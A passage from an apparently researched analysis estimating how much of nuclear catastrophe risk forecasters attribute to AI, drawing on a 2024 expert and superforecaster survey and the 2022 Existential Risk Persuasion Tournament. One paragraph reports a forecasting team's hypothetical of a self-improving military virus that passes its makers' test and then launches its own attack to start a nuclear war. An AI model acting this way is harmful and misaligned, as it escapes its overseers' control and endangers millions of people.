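| "Failsafe" reviews of the risk of accidental or mistaken launch | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ratification of the test ban treaty | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Treaty ending production of material for bombs | 0.91 | 0.97 |
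| All six together | 0.5 | 0.58 |

The median expert thought the AI agreement would help as much as having every nuclear-armed state check its own systems for ways they could start a war by mistake. The middle half of experts gave relative risks from 0.6 to 0.96, and the middle half of superforecasters gave relative risks from 0.83 to 0.98.

Of the 94 experts in this part of the analysis, 78% thought the agreement would lower the risk and 22% thought it would make no difference. Among 37 superforecasters, the figures were 86% and 14%. Nobody in either group thought it would raise the risk.

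The moratorium would exempt useful and low-risk systems, so a person who expects AI to catch false alarms has no reason to object to it. That unanimity is therefore not strong evidence that AI in NC3 does no good. Nobody thought that the test ban, the communications network, the failsafe reviews or the treaty on bomb material would raise the risk either. Ending the president's sole authority was the only proposal that anyone expected to raise it, and only 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters did.

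The median expert gave a 20% chance that the P5 would adopt the agreement by the start of 2030, three years after the original deadline, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The medians were 30% and 12% on the assumption that a non-profit had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted.

### From the agreement to AI's share

None of the participants estimated AI's share of the risk, so what follows is an inference from their answers. Suppose that the agreement acts only by preventing harm from AI. Let G be the gross harmful share, the fraction of the risk that comes from wars AI starts, without subtracting any that it prevents. Let e be the fraction of that harm which the agreement would remove. Then the relative risk r is

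r = 1 − eG, so G = (1 − r)/e.

The agreement can't remove more than all of the harm, so e is at most 1 and G is at least 1 − r. The gross harmful share is therefore at least 20% (1 − 0.8) for the median expert and at least 7% (1 − 0.93) for the median superforecaster. This minimum ranges from 4% to 40% for the middle half of experts and from 2% to 17% for the middle half of superforecasters.

The minimum applies only if the agreement would work perfectly. An expert who answers 0.8 and thinks the agreement would prevent half of AI's harm must think AI's harmful share is 40%. If the expert thinks it would prevent only a quarter, the share is 80%. For a superforecaster who answers 0.93, the same two assumptions give 14% and 28%.

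These shares refer to the forecaster's ordinary forecast, which already allows for the chance that the P5 adopt the agreement. If they never do, the risk and AI's share of it are both only slightly higher. With the median expert's 20% chance of adoption, AI's minimum share rises from 20% to about 24%. With the superforecasters' 9%, it rises from 7% to just under 8%.

### Would the agreement do anything besides restrict AI?

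The weakest assumption in the calculation above is probably that the agreement would affect the probability of nuclear war only through AI. To write a joint framework, officials from rival nuclear powers would have to meet and explain something about how their command systems work. These meetings could build trust or give officials contacts to call in a crisis, even if the moratorium itself achieved nothing.

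Ten of the experts answered questions about China and the United States. Their median estimate was that regular, high-level talks between the two on nuclear issues would cut the global risk of catastrophe by 25%, compared with 20% for the AI agreement. Ten people are too few to rely on, and regular meetings of senior officials are a bigger commitment than one negotiation about AI. But if talks alone can cut the risk by 25%, some of the 20% could easily come from the talks held to negotiate the AI agreement. If five of the 20 percentage points did, the minimum harmful share would fall to 15%, and if all of them did, we could learn nothing about AI from the answers.

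The policy questions, unlike the event questions, were only about causal effects, so participants should have ignored what an agreement on AI would reveal about relations between the states. But it may have been hard to imagine Russia and the United States signing a moratorium without also imagining that they had become friendlier.

### Did experts give every policy too much credit?

People who have just read a page about a sensible-sounding policy may expect it to have some effect. The median expert estimated that each of the three least effective policies would reduce the risk by 9% or 10%. If experts would give roughly that figure to any reasonable proposal, only about half of the 20% reduction they estimated for the AI agreement is specific to AI. Superforecasters estimated 3% to 5% for the same three policies, which would leave 2% to 4% specific to AI. But a test ban may really reduce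 the risk by a tenth, in which case the estimate for it is no reason to discount the one for the AI agreement.

The question about all six policies together provides a partial check on the answers about single policies. If the policies worked independently, the experts' six relative risks would multiply to about 0.35, a 65% reduction, but the median expert expected a 50% reduction when asked directly. The superforecasters' relative risks multiply to about 0.64, a 36% reduction, and their direct answer was 42%. Only the experts' answers about single policies therefore look too optimistic compared with their answer about all six.

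One explanation is that the experts overrated each policy when they considered it alone. If all six effects are scaled down in proportion so that they multiply to 0.5, the AI agreement's reduction falls to about 14%. The other explanation is that the policies overlap. For instance, failsafe reviews and the AI framework would both look for causes of false alarms, so they might prevent some of the same alarms. In that case, the AI agreement could still achieve the full 20% reduction if states adopted it alone. The published medians aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and multiplying medians is only approximate.

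Experts with more years of experience tended to expect less from policies in general, so their answers about AI would probably imply a minimum share below 20%. This wouldn't necessarily mean that they worry less about AI, since they may doubt policies because they have watched more agreements fail.

### How much of AI's harm does the agreement miss?

The previous two problems suggest that 20% is too high. The narrow scope of the agreement suggests the opposite.

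The agreement binds five of the nine nuclear-armed states and leaves out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The median expert thought there was about a 15% chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurred, would mainly come from India and Pakistan. If the agreement did nothing about that part of the risk, it would have to cut the remaining 85% by about 24% to reduce the total risk by 20%.

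The agreement also applies only to NC3. It would cover false warnings, bad advice to leaders and automated launch, and it would at least start talks about cyberattacks. It would not cover AI outside the nuclear command system that finds submarines or mobile missiles, or a state that attacks because it fears a rival's lead in AI. An expert who gives 0.8 and also worries about these other channels must think that AI's total harmful share is above 20%.

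Many participants seem more likely to have missed how weak and partial the agreement was than to believe AI is so dangerous that even this agreement would remove a fifth of the risk. The survey covered 23 policies and each participant answered questions on nine, so it would be easy to remember a moratorium on "some applications" as a ban on dangerous AI.

If experts did have a complete ban in mind, e is close to 1, and the 20% is close to their estimate of AI's harmful share in NC3 rather than a minimum. With some allowance for the value of the talks, a fair reading would then be 10% to 20% for the median expert and a few percent for the median superforecaster. These ranges rest on a judgment about how people probably understood the question, and someone who takes the description literally would give higher ones.

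Neither range is the net share, because the moratorium would still allow uses of AI that prevent wars. The answers therefore don't measure how many wars AI might prevent. An expert could estimate a relative risk of 0.8 under the moratorium and still think that AI makes the world slightly safer on balance.

### Why 20% of 5% comes out as half a point

The median expert put the risk at 5% and thought the AI agreement would cut it by 20%. Multiplying these medians gives a reduction of 1 percentage point, but the median reduction in percentage points was only 0.5. For superforecasters, the median risk was 1% and the median cut was 7%, which multiply to 0.07 points, while the reported median reduction was 0.04 points.

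Nobody made an arithmetical mistake. The three medians can belong to three different people. Imagine a panel of three experts:

| Expert | Risk | Relative risk | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 20% | 0.8 | 4 |

The median risk is B's 5%, and the median relative risk is C's 0.8. Multiplying them implies a fall from 5% to 4%, which no one on the panel expects. The median reduction is 0.5 percentage points, the same as the real experts reported.

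The relative risks and the reductions in percentage points also cover slightly different groups of experts. Two experts put the risk of catastrophe at zero, so their relative risk would require dividing by zero and is undefined, but Williams and colleagues include them in the reductions in percentage points.

The gap is much larger for some other policies. Ratifying the test ban treaty has a median relative risk of 0.9, so multiplying the medians gives a reduction of 0.5 points, ten times the reported median of 0.05. Dividing one published median by another is therefore the wrong way to calculate AI's share. Dividing the experts' median reduction of 0.5 points by their median risk of 5% gives 10%, half the share implied by the relative risks. The median relative risk is the better starting point, because each person's ratio compares two of their own forecasts. The reduction in points measures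 how much safer the typical expert thinks the world would become. On that measure the experts' 0.5 points are more than ten times the superforecasters' 0.04, while the two groups' implied minimum shares differ only by a factor of three.

### Launches by mistake

The first survey asked about three kinds of nuclear detonation before 2030, excluding tests. The inadvertent kind, where leaders launch because they wrongly believe they are under attack, is the most relevant to AI. The question's rules mention false alarms and malfunctions that wrongly suggest an attack, so a launch caused by a false warning from AI would count.

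| Detonation before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: relative risk | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

Learning that an inadvertent detonation would happen tripled the median forecast of catastrophe in both groups. The increase reflects how dangerous participants thought such a detonation would be, whatever its cause. It doesn't estimate AI's effect on the risk, because participants didn't say how often they thought AI would be the cause.

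The figures give a rough sense of how much AI could affect catastrophe risk through false warnings. Multiplying the chance of a detonation by its relative risk gives the share of total catastrophe risk that lies in futures where that detonation happens. For experts, this share is about 4% for inadvertent detonations (1.3% × 3) and 4% for deliberate ones (1% × 4). For superforecasters, it is 0.3% and about 3.4%, respectively.

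All these fractions look too small. More than a quarter of the forecast period falls before 2030, so if the risk were steady, more than a quarter of the catastrophes would too. But the two routes together come to only 8% for experts and under 4% for superforecasters, probably because multiplying medians has again distorted the result. The balance between the two routes is more informative than their size, since the same problem affects both. Experts seem to think that mistaken launches and deliberate attacks contribute about equally, while superforecasters seem to think that deliberate attacks contribute about eleven times as much as mistaken launches.

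This could explain some of the difference between 20% and 7%. If half of the risk comes from mistaken launches, AI would account for 20% of the total risk by causing 40% of those launches. If mistaken launches make up only a twelfth of the risk, as the superforecasters' medians suggest, AI would have to cause most of them to account for 7%. More likely, superforecasters who expect the agreement to help are thinking partly of other dangers, such as AI giving bad advice in a real crisis, where leaders know the facts and escalate anyway.

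Individual estimates varied too much to support a stronger conclusion. The middle half of experts put the chance of an inadvertent detonation between 0.1% and 10% and its relative risk between 1.3 and 18.5. An expert who gives a 10% chance and a relative risk of 5 thinks that half of the catastrophe risk lies in futures where such a detonation happens before 2030.

The answers about accidental detonations show why a conditional forecast can be a poor guide to causes. About half of experts would raise their forecast of catastrophe after an accident, but roughly 15% of participants would lower it, because the shock might push governments to make their weapons safer. If an AI system set off a weapon without orders, some forecasters might similarly lower their forecasts, even if they thought that such AI systems were dangerous.

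### Submarines that are easier to find

Participants also considered a scenario about the missile submarines of China, Russia and the United States. In it, most of a panel of at least five experts agree on 1 January 2030 that better detection or tracking has made at least one of these fleets significantly less reliable for retaliation than in 2024. The median participant in each group wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe.

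This is surprising, because specialists think tracking hidden forces is one of the main ways AI could undermine deterrence. There are several reasons not to conclude that this tracking contributes nothing to the risk.

The median estimate was no change, but many participants thought that detectable submarines would affect the risk, and they disagreed about whether it would rise or fall. The result also covers detection by any means. The background material for the question listed underwater drones, quantum sensors, better acoustics and larger sensor networks, so a participant could easily have answered without thinking about AI.

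The question's rules also exclude part of the danger. The panel would have to find that submarines were already less reliable. It wouldn't count if American commanders announced in 2028 that they expected to lose confidence in their submarines by 2035, or if a navy had to improve its submarines to keep them hidden and succeeded. A participant could therefore share Geist and Lohn's worry about states that doubt their deterrent before the threat is real, and still answer that the event in the question would not change the risk.

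The answer is still a useful corrective to the workshops. Most of the nuclear experts did not say that exposed submarines would double the risk, though they had hours to think about it. They don't seem to regard exposed submarines as a likely cause of 10 million deaths, at least before 2030. They may have thought that a country with a vulnerable fleet would still have enough missiles on land, or that no government would risk trying to destroy every submarine at once.

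### Pledges and vulnerable command systems

The first survey also included a pledge that humans will stay in control of launching nuclear weapons. The pledge would require public statements from all eight states that openly acknowledge having these weapons, which excludes Israel. The United States, Britain and France had already made a joint statement that would qualify, so only the other five still needed to make one.

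The difference between forecasts with and without the pledge doesn't measure AI's share of the risk. Even with a pledge, AI could still give false warnings or slanted advice to the human who keeps control. The pledge may also change nothing in states that never meant to automate a launch. And if North Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and China all made the pledge, that would reveal a lot about relations between them, which participants in the first survey were free to take into account.

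Another question asked how likely it was that a panel would agree that nuclear weapons and their command systems had become significantly more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats. The panel would consider cyberattacks and data analysis, both of which AI could improve, but also the range and accuracy of conventional missiles, so a forecaster's answer to this question also mixes AI with other causes.

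### Experts or superforecasters

The two groups imply different shares, so it matters which deserves more trust. Most of the survey's questions will take years to resolve, although a few, such as the number of warheads in 2026, will resolve sooner. As an interim test, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answer, because people who do this well have sometimes also been good at forecasting real events.

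Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the experts' median forecast of catastrophe, but experts were better at predicting what other experts would say about the events before 2030. The third of experts who were worst at guessing the median forecast of catastrophe gave the highest forecasts, with a median of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third and 0.5% for the middle third. This is only a weak reason to be cautious about the highest estimates, because someone who thinks the risk is 25% and assumes that colleagues agree will guess the median badly even if the risk really is 25%.

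The test doesn't help us choose between 20% and 7%. In both groups, Williams and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well people predicted the experts' answers and how effective they thought the policies would be. Experts know more about how warning systems and launch procedures work, which should help them judge what AI could break. Superforecasters have more practice at keeping small probabilities consistent with each other, and their answers about the six policies are more consistent than the experts'. Neither group had special knowledge of how good AI would be by 2045.

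## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Two years before its survey of nuclear experts, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants separately estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons and of one caused by AI. A nuclear war started by AI could count as both, so the two estimates together limit how much of the nuclear risk forecasters could have attributed to AI. That limit is very loose, except in the years before 2030.

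### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields, so only 13 nuclear specialists and about 30 AI specialists answered the main questions about their own subjects.

Shortly before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk. They score forecasts once the outcome is known, which gives participants no incentive to forecast 2100 accurately. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The organisers also awarded prizes for good written arguments.

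Participants went through four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, superforecasters and experts could see each other's arguments and try to change each other's minds. Each team wrote a "rationale" summarising its discussion. Respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

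*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants disagreed widely, most of all about AI, and that their views converged very little through discussion. The tournament's format may partly explain this. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous (quoted in the comments under Hadshar's write-up of the AI results).

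The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One reader also reported that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. The experts who left may well have been those who doubted that existential risk was worth months of debate.

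### The forecasts

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. These are the median forecasts from the final stage:

| Catastrophe | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear | 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
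| AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The panel had only thirteen people, but the other experts gave similar nuclear forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for 2100 was 8% among 45 experts from unrelated fields and 7.24% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally.

The superforecasters' nuclear forecast is surprisingly high compared with the 2024 forecast from Williams and colleagues' superforecasters, who gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. If the 2022 group's forecast rises steadily between 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 1.5% by 2045, for a catastrophe at least 80 times deadlier. A catastrophe that large can't be more probable than one that kills over 10 million people, so the two groups must have disagreed about the basic level of risk. The 2022 tournament started a few months after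 Russia invaded Ukraine, which may explain some of the difference.

Superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as AI catastrophe, but they reversed the order for human extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. Their medians were 0.074% for extinction by nuclear weapons and 0.38% for extinction by AI. Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median suggests that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 18% of AI catastrophes. The two percentages should have been closer if superforecasters had mostly imagined AI killing people by starting a nuclear war. They seem to have given considerable weight to other dangers, and the teams discussed engineered diseases, tiny self-copying machines and AI systems that strip the planet of resources. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate,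 though, and superforecasters may still have considered AI-caused nuclear war the most likely kind of AI catastrophe short of extinction.

### Would a nuclear war started by AI count in both forecasts?

The organisers worded the nuclear question in terms of "incidents involving nuclear weapons" rather than "nuclear war" so that they wouldn't have to define war. Deaths counted if nuclear weapons were their direct or proximate cause. This included deaths from a nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight.

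The organisers used a strict but-for test, under which the weapons were a proximate cause only if the catastrophe would have been extremely unlikely without their substantial involvement in the year before. Their rule of thumb was that the weapons weren't the cause if the catastrophe would have been about as likely even if the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work.

Under these rules, it doesn't matter why someone used the weapons. If leaders launched nuclear weapons because an AI system wrongly reported an attack, and a tenth of humanity died, the deaths would count as a nuclear catastrophe. The same would be true if a government started the war because AI had located its enemy's submarines.

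Whether the forecasts cover a launch by the AI system itself is slightly less clear. The institute says it did not ask forecasters to consider accidental detonations, and a launch that no leader ordered might count as one. But one accidental explosion couldn't kill 800 million people. Other states would have to retaliate on purpose to reach that threshold, and few forecasters would have left out a war like that.

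Hadshar reports that the AI extinction question asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction" or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The AI catastrophe question had the same 10% threshold and five-year period as the nuclear one. When discussing it, several teams treated nuclear war as one way AI could kill that many people. A nuclear war that AI clearly started therefore belongs in both forecasts, at least as these forecasters understood the AI question.

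It is harder to say how clear AI's role would have to be. Since the two catastrophe questions match in other respects, the organisers probably meant "cause" in the same strict sense for AI. Assume that they did, and consider three wars:

- On a quiet day, an AI system reports a massive attack that isn't happening, and the leaders believe it and launch. Without the system, war that day would have been extremely unlikely, so AI caused it.
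- In a severe crisis that could easily have led to nuclear war anyway, an AI adviser recommends striking first, and the leaders do. AI did not cause the war under the test.
- Rival states spend the 2030s building larger arsenals because they fear each other's AI, and fight in 2045. AI's contribution came more than a year before the war, so it doesn't count unless AI was also heavily involved in the final year.

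The rule of thumb about failure works well for bombs, which do no harm if they fail, but badly for AI, because an AI failure may be what starts the war. Two forecasters who both followed the rules carefully could disagree about whether a malfunctioning AI system had "caused" anything.

### The largest possible overlap

A catastrophe that counts as both nuclear and AI-caused can't be more probable than a nuclear catastrophe or an AI catastrophe. Dividing the smaller of those two forecasts by the nuclear forecast therefore gives the largest share of the nuclear risk that could also be AI risk. No participant gave these shares, which are inferred from the medians.

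| By | Superforecasters: largest overlap | Share of nuclear risk | Experts: largest overlap | Share of nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.35% | 35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 40% | 3.4% | 100% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 53% | 8% | 100% |

Only the superforecasters' forecasts for 2030 usefully limit how much of the nuclear risk they could have attributed to AI. They gave AI a one in ten thousand chance of killing a tenth of humanity by then, so they can't have thought that AI would directly cause many of the nuclear catastrophes they feared in the 2020s. Their forecasts for 2100 are consistent with AI causing anywhere from none to half of the nuclear risk. The experts' forecasts for 2050 set no limit, because the AI experts gave a higher probability to an AI catastrophe than the nuclear experts gave to a nuclear one.

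The overlap could also be zero in every row. For example, someone who fears AI only because it could help to design a pathogen might put the probability of AI catastrophe at 12% and of nuclear catastrophe at 8%, and see no connection between them.

Even the superforecasters' limits are weaker than they look, because here too the medians can come from different people. Here is an imaginary panel of three:

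| Forecaster | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| B | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 100% |

A and C could both believe that AI will cause every nuclear catastrophe, even though the medians of 4% and 2% suggest that AI could account for at most half of the nuclear risk.

The limit in percentage points is more reliable for superforecasters, because the same people answered both questions. Nobody's overlap can exceed their own AI forecast, so the median overlap by 2100 can't exceed the median AI forecast of 2.13%. This reasoning doesn't apply to the experts, because the 13 nuclear experts and the 30 AI experts were different people. The experts' result also depends heavily on which AI experts are included. Hadshar reports that the five who were best at predicting other people's forecasts put AI catastrophe by 2100 at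 3%, not 12%, which lowers the largest possible share from 100% to 38%.

Individual answers about extinction differ enough that the ranking of nuclear and AI risk can depend on which percentile is compared. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* excludes answers of zero and finds that, at the fifth percentile, the estimated yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons was about seven times the risk from AI. The superforecasters' median estimate was higher for AI than for nuclear weapons.

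### Does the total risk reveal the overlap?

Another way to look for the overlap is to add up the risks from each cause and compare the sum with the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, which the organisers asked about separately. If forecasters expected many catastrophes to count as both nuclear and AI-caused, the sum would count those catastrophes twice and could exceed the risk from any cause.

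The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for diseases (natural and engineered) and 0.05% for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. These add up to 7.98%, which is less than their median of 9.05% for the total, so there is no sign of double counting.

The total also includes unlisted causes, such as conventional war or some unknown technology. The overlap is zero if those causes contribute 1.07%, but it could be a full percentage point, or a quarter of the nuclear risk, if they contribute 2.07%. The comparison is also weakened because most of the forecasters gave the disease figures in a separate survey after the tournament, and because sums of medians are unreliable. It is consistent with forecasters keeping the risks strictly apart, but it doesn't rule out that they saw a large overlap.

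### Effects that the test misses

The overlap includes only wars that AI caused in the strict sense. The AI-attributable share includes every increase in the probability of nuclear war due to AI, so it can exceed the overlap and even the limits in the table.

Suppose that competition over AI makes governments more suspicious of each other, so that the chance of nuclear catastrophe in every year until 2100 is a quarter higher than it would be without AI. AI's share of the risk is then 20%. But any particular war would still not have been "extremely unlikely" without AI, so a forecaster could believe all this and put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at zero. The 2% limit for superforecasters before 2030 therefore applies to sudden, traceable causes such as a false warning, and is little guide to the effects of fear, haste or a larger arsenal.

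AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always ultimately depend on political and military decisions. If so, the strict test for AI would exclude even more nuclear wars, and few would meet it, however much AI had affected the politics.

The superforecasters don't seem to have expected much of an arms race, though. Their median forecast for the world's nuclear warheads was 12,700 in 2024, 12,900 in 2030 and 13,500 in 2040, a rise of about 6% in 16 years. They expected the number of nuclear-armed states to grow from nine to eleven by 2050. These forecasts don't rule out a race focused more on speed and accuracy than on numbers, but a forecaster who expected AI to frighten states into building many more weapons would have forecast more warheads.

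### The yearly risk hardly changes

The organisers asked about three dates, so the risk in each period can be separated from the risk in the others. If F₁ is the forecast for an earlier date and F₂ the forecast for a date n years later, the constant yearly risk f between them is

f = 1 − ((1 − F₂)/(1 − F₁))^(1/n).

The superforecasters' nuclear forecasts imply a yearly risk of 1 − (0.96/0.9817)^(1/50), or about 0.045%, between 2050 and 2100. The table shows the yearly risk for each period, with the time from the end of the tournament to the end of 2030 counted as about eight years.

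| Catastrophe and group | To 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 0.126% | 0.123% | 0.098% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.044% | 0.239% | 0.153% |

The forecast nuclear risk stays nearly flat, declining slightly after 2050. The forecast AI risk rises after 2030, by a factor of about 30 among superforecasters and five among AI experts.

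Superforecasters do not seem to have expected nuclear war to be the main form of AI catastrophe, since their nuclear forecast barely rose when their AI forecast jumped. The annual AI risk rose by 0.035 percentage points, which would have raised the annual nuclear risk from 0.063% to almost 0.1% if the added catastrophes were nuclear wars. The nuclear risk rose to only 0.067%, and even this rise disappears if "by 2030" means the start of the year.

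Estimating AI's share from the flat line means assuming that the yearly risk without AI would stay at 0.063% for the rest of the century. Under that assumption, AI's share would be about 7% between 2030 and 2050 and about −40% after that. A negative share would mean that AI prevented more nuclear catastrophes than it caused.

The assumption about the risk without AI is the weak point. Forecasters had reason to think that the early 2020s were unusually dangerous. The institute also asked about a smaller event, the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people. The superforecasters who answered gave it a 1.5% chance by 2024 and 4% by 2030, or about 0.7% a year at first and 0.4% afterwards. If they expected the risk of a much larger catastrophe to fall too, from 0.063% a year without AI to 0.04% after 2030, AI would have to add 0.027 percentage points a year to keep the total at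 0.067%. Its share of the risk between 2030 and 2050 would then be 40%.

A slight fall in the estimated yearly risk over time can also come from uncertainty alone. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is constant but doesn't know whether it is high or low. If the world reaches 2050 without a nuclear catastrophe, the high figure becomes less plausible, so the forecaster's estimate for later years is lower even though the risk itself hasn't changed.

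### What the teams wrote about nuclear risk

Much of the nuclear discussion in the written rationales was about the past. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Most of those who gave one for nuclear catastrophe said zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

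Some forecasters who started from zero used the "rule of three". If something has not happened in n years, 3/n is roughly the highest yearly probability compatible with that record at 95% confidence. For 77 years, that is 3.9% a year. The superforecasters' final estimate was about 60 times lower, so they must also have had other reasons to think a catastrophe on this scale unlikely.

One such reason was the difficulty of killing so many people. Many participants thought it would take a large number of weapons aimed at cities, or a severe nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Several pointed out that no one has been able to test the climate models, and that much of the research comes from people who campaign for arms control.

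Near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis or false alarms in which the major powers narrowly avoided nuclear conflict, led forecasters to give higher estimates. Some forecasters counted these incidents and estimated the chance that each could have ended in war. One team said that members with higher forecasts gave more weight to the near misses and to the poor behaviour of leaders that led up to them.

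Among specific wars, forecasters most often imagined Russia using nuclear weapons because it was losing in Ukraine or because Vladimir Putin thought his regime was in danger. Superforecasters also rated Russia the most likely country to be the first to use a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power or its ally by 2030, giving it a 1% chance. North Korea was second, at 0.35%.

One team described two camps, one that spread the probability evenly over time and one that thought the period before the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous. Neither view implies a higher yearly risk in the 2040s than in the 2020s, which someone would expect if they thought AI would make nuclear war much more likely.

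### What the teams wrote about AI and nuclear war

Teams disagreed about AI and nuclear weapons when they discussed the AI questions. The team member who expressed the most worry argued that armed forces adopt new technology with too much confidence and too little understanding. This person thought the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was increasing, especially through armed forces outside the West.

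Another team imagined a military computer virus that can improve itself. Its makers train it to take over an enemy's control systems and start a nuclear war, and it passes their test. It then decides to prove itself in reality and attacks on 1 May, when military parades provide cover. If enough people died, this would clearly count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one.

The sceptics mostly argued that governments would keep AI away from nuclear weapons. A member of one team saw no benefit in giving AI control, because nuclear warfare has built-in delays that make faster decisions useless, and thought a misread sensor could be disastrous. Another team's rationale relies partly on a human always staying in the loop, but also includes a warning that armed forces want to respond faster to a suspected attack and may involve advanced AI in the decision because they wrongly think it is less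 likely than a person to launch by mistake.

These sceptical arguments are about control of the weapons. They don't address the concern from RAND's workshops that AI could make a state fear its missiles wouldn't survive an attack. One team came close to that subject when it wrote that AI might make a nuclear first strike more or less possible, or might have little effect on deterrence.

### When they expected general AI

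Forecasters who thought powerful AI was far away had less reason to include it in their nuclear estimates. The organisers asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would exist, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the judge. Both groups thought AGI likely by 2100, with the AI experts somewhat more confident. The median forecast for when an AI system would pass a demanding Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, was 2060 among superforecasters and 2045 among experts.

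Superforecasters saw almost no AI risk before 2030, which is consistent with these dates. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A forecaster who expected AGI much sooner might have answered both sets of questions differently.

A survey after the tournament shows how much assuming AGI changed forecasts of extinction. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Assuming that AGI arrived by 2070, they put the probability of human extinction at 1%. The two figures are not exactly comparable because the second covers extinction from any cause. A similar pair of forecasts for nuclear catastrophe, with and without AGI, would have been far more useful for estimating AI's share of the risk than anything in the main tournament.

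### Why didn't the nuclear forecasts rise?

At least three things could explain why forecasters expected much more danger from AI after 2030 but no more from nuclear weapons.

Participants may have left AI out of their nuclear forecasts. They knew that AI had its own questions, so someone who pictured AI starting a nuclear war could easily have counted that war only under AI, although the rules required counting it under both. Consistent with this, the teams made arguments about AI and nuclear weapons under the AI questions, and the total shows no visible double counting.

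If this is what happened, the nuclear forecasts are closer to the risk without AI than to the full risk, and the largest share has to be recalculated. For superforecasters, the full nuclear risk by 2100 could be as high as 4% plus 2.13%, or 6.13%. The largest share for directly caused wars would then be 2.13/6.13, or 35%, instead of 53%. For the experts, it would be 12/20, or 60%.

They may instead have expected AI's benefits and harms to cancel out. The team that thought AI could make first strikes either easier or harder was open to this, and better warning systems could prevent some of the false alarms that worried people in the Cold War. But for the yearly risk to stay flat, the benefits would have to grow at about the same pace as the harms for decades. It would be surprising if most forecasters believed this, especially without making it central to their arguments.

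The simplest explanation is that the forecasters extrapolated from history. A forecaster could count nuclear wars or near misses since 1945, adjust the result for how hard it is to kill 800 million people, and apply the same annual risk to every future year. This method leaves out any effect of advanced AI because it relies on a period without it. This explanation also fits the arguments that the institute found to be most frequent and most influential.

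Extrapolation probably explains most of the pattern, and some forecasters probably also counted AI's risks only in the separate question about AI. The evidence is not conclusive because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, team members contributed unevenly to the rationales and did not write down everything that influenced them. A superforecaster could have raised an estimate slightly for AI in the 2040s and lowered it slightly because the war in Ukraine would be over, without recording either adjustment.

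Forecasters who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and diseases. The correlation between the AI and nuclear estimates could reflect a belief that AI would cause nuclear wars, but the high disease estimates suggest that general pessimism or optimism could explain it equally well. The experts' specialist knowledge doesn't settle whose estimates to prefer, because experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

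## Questions on public forecasting platforms

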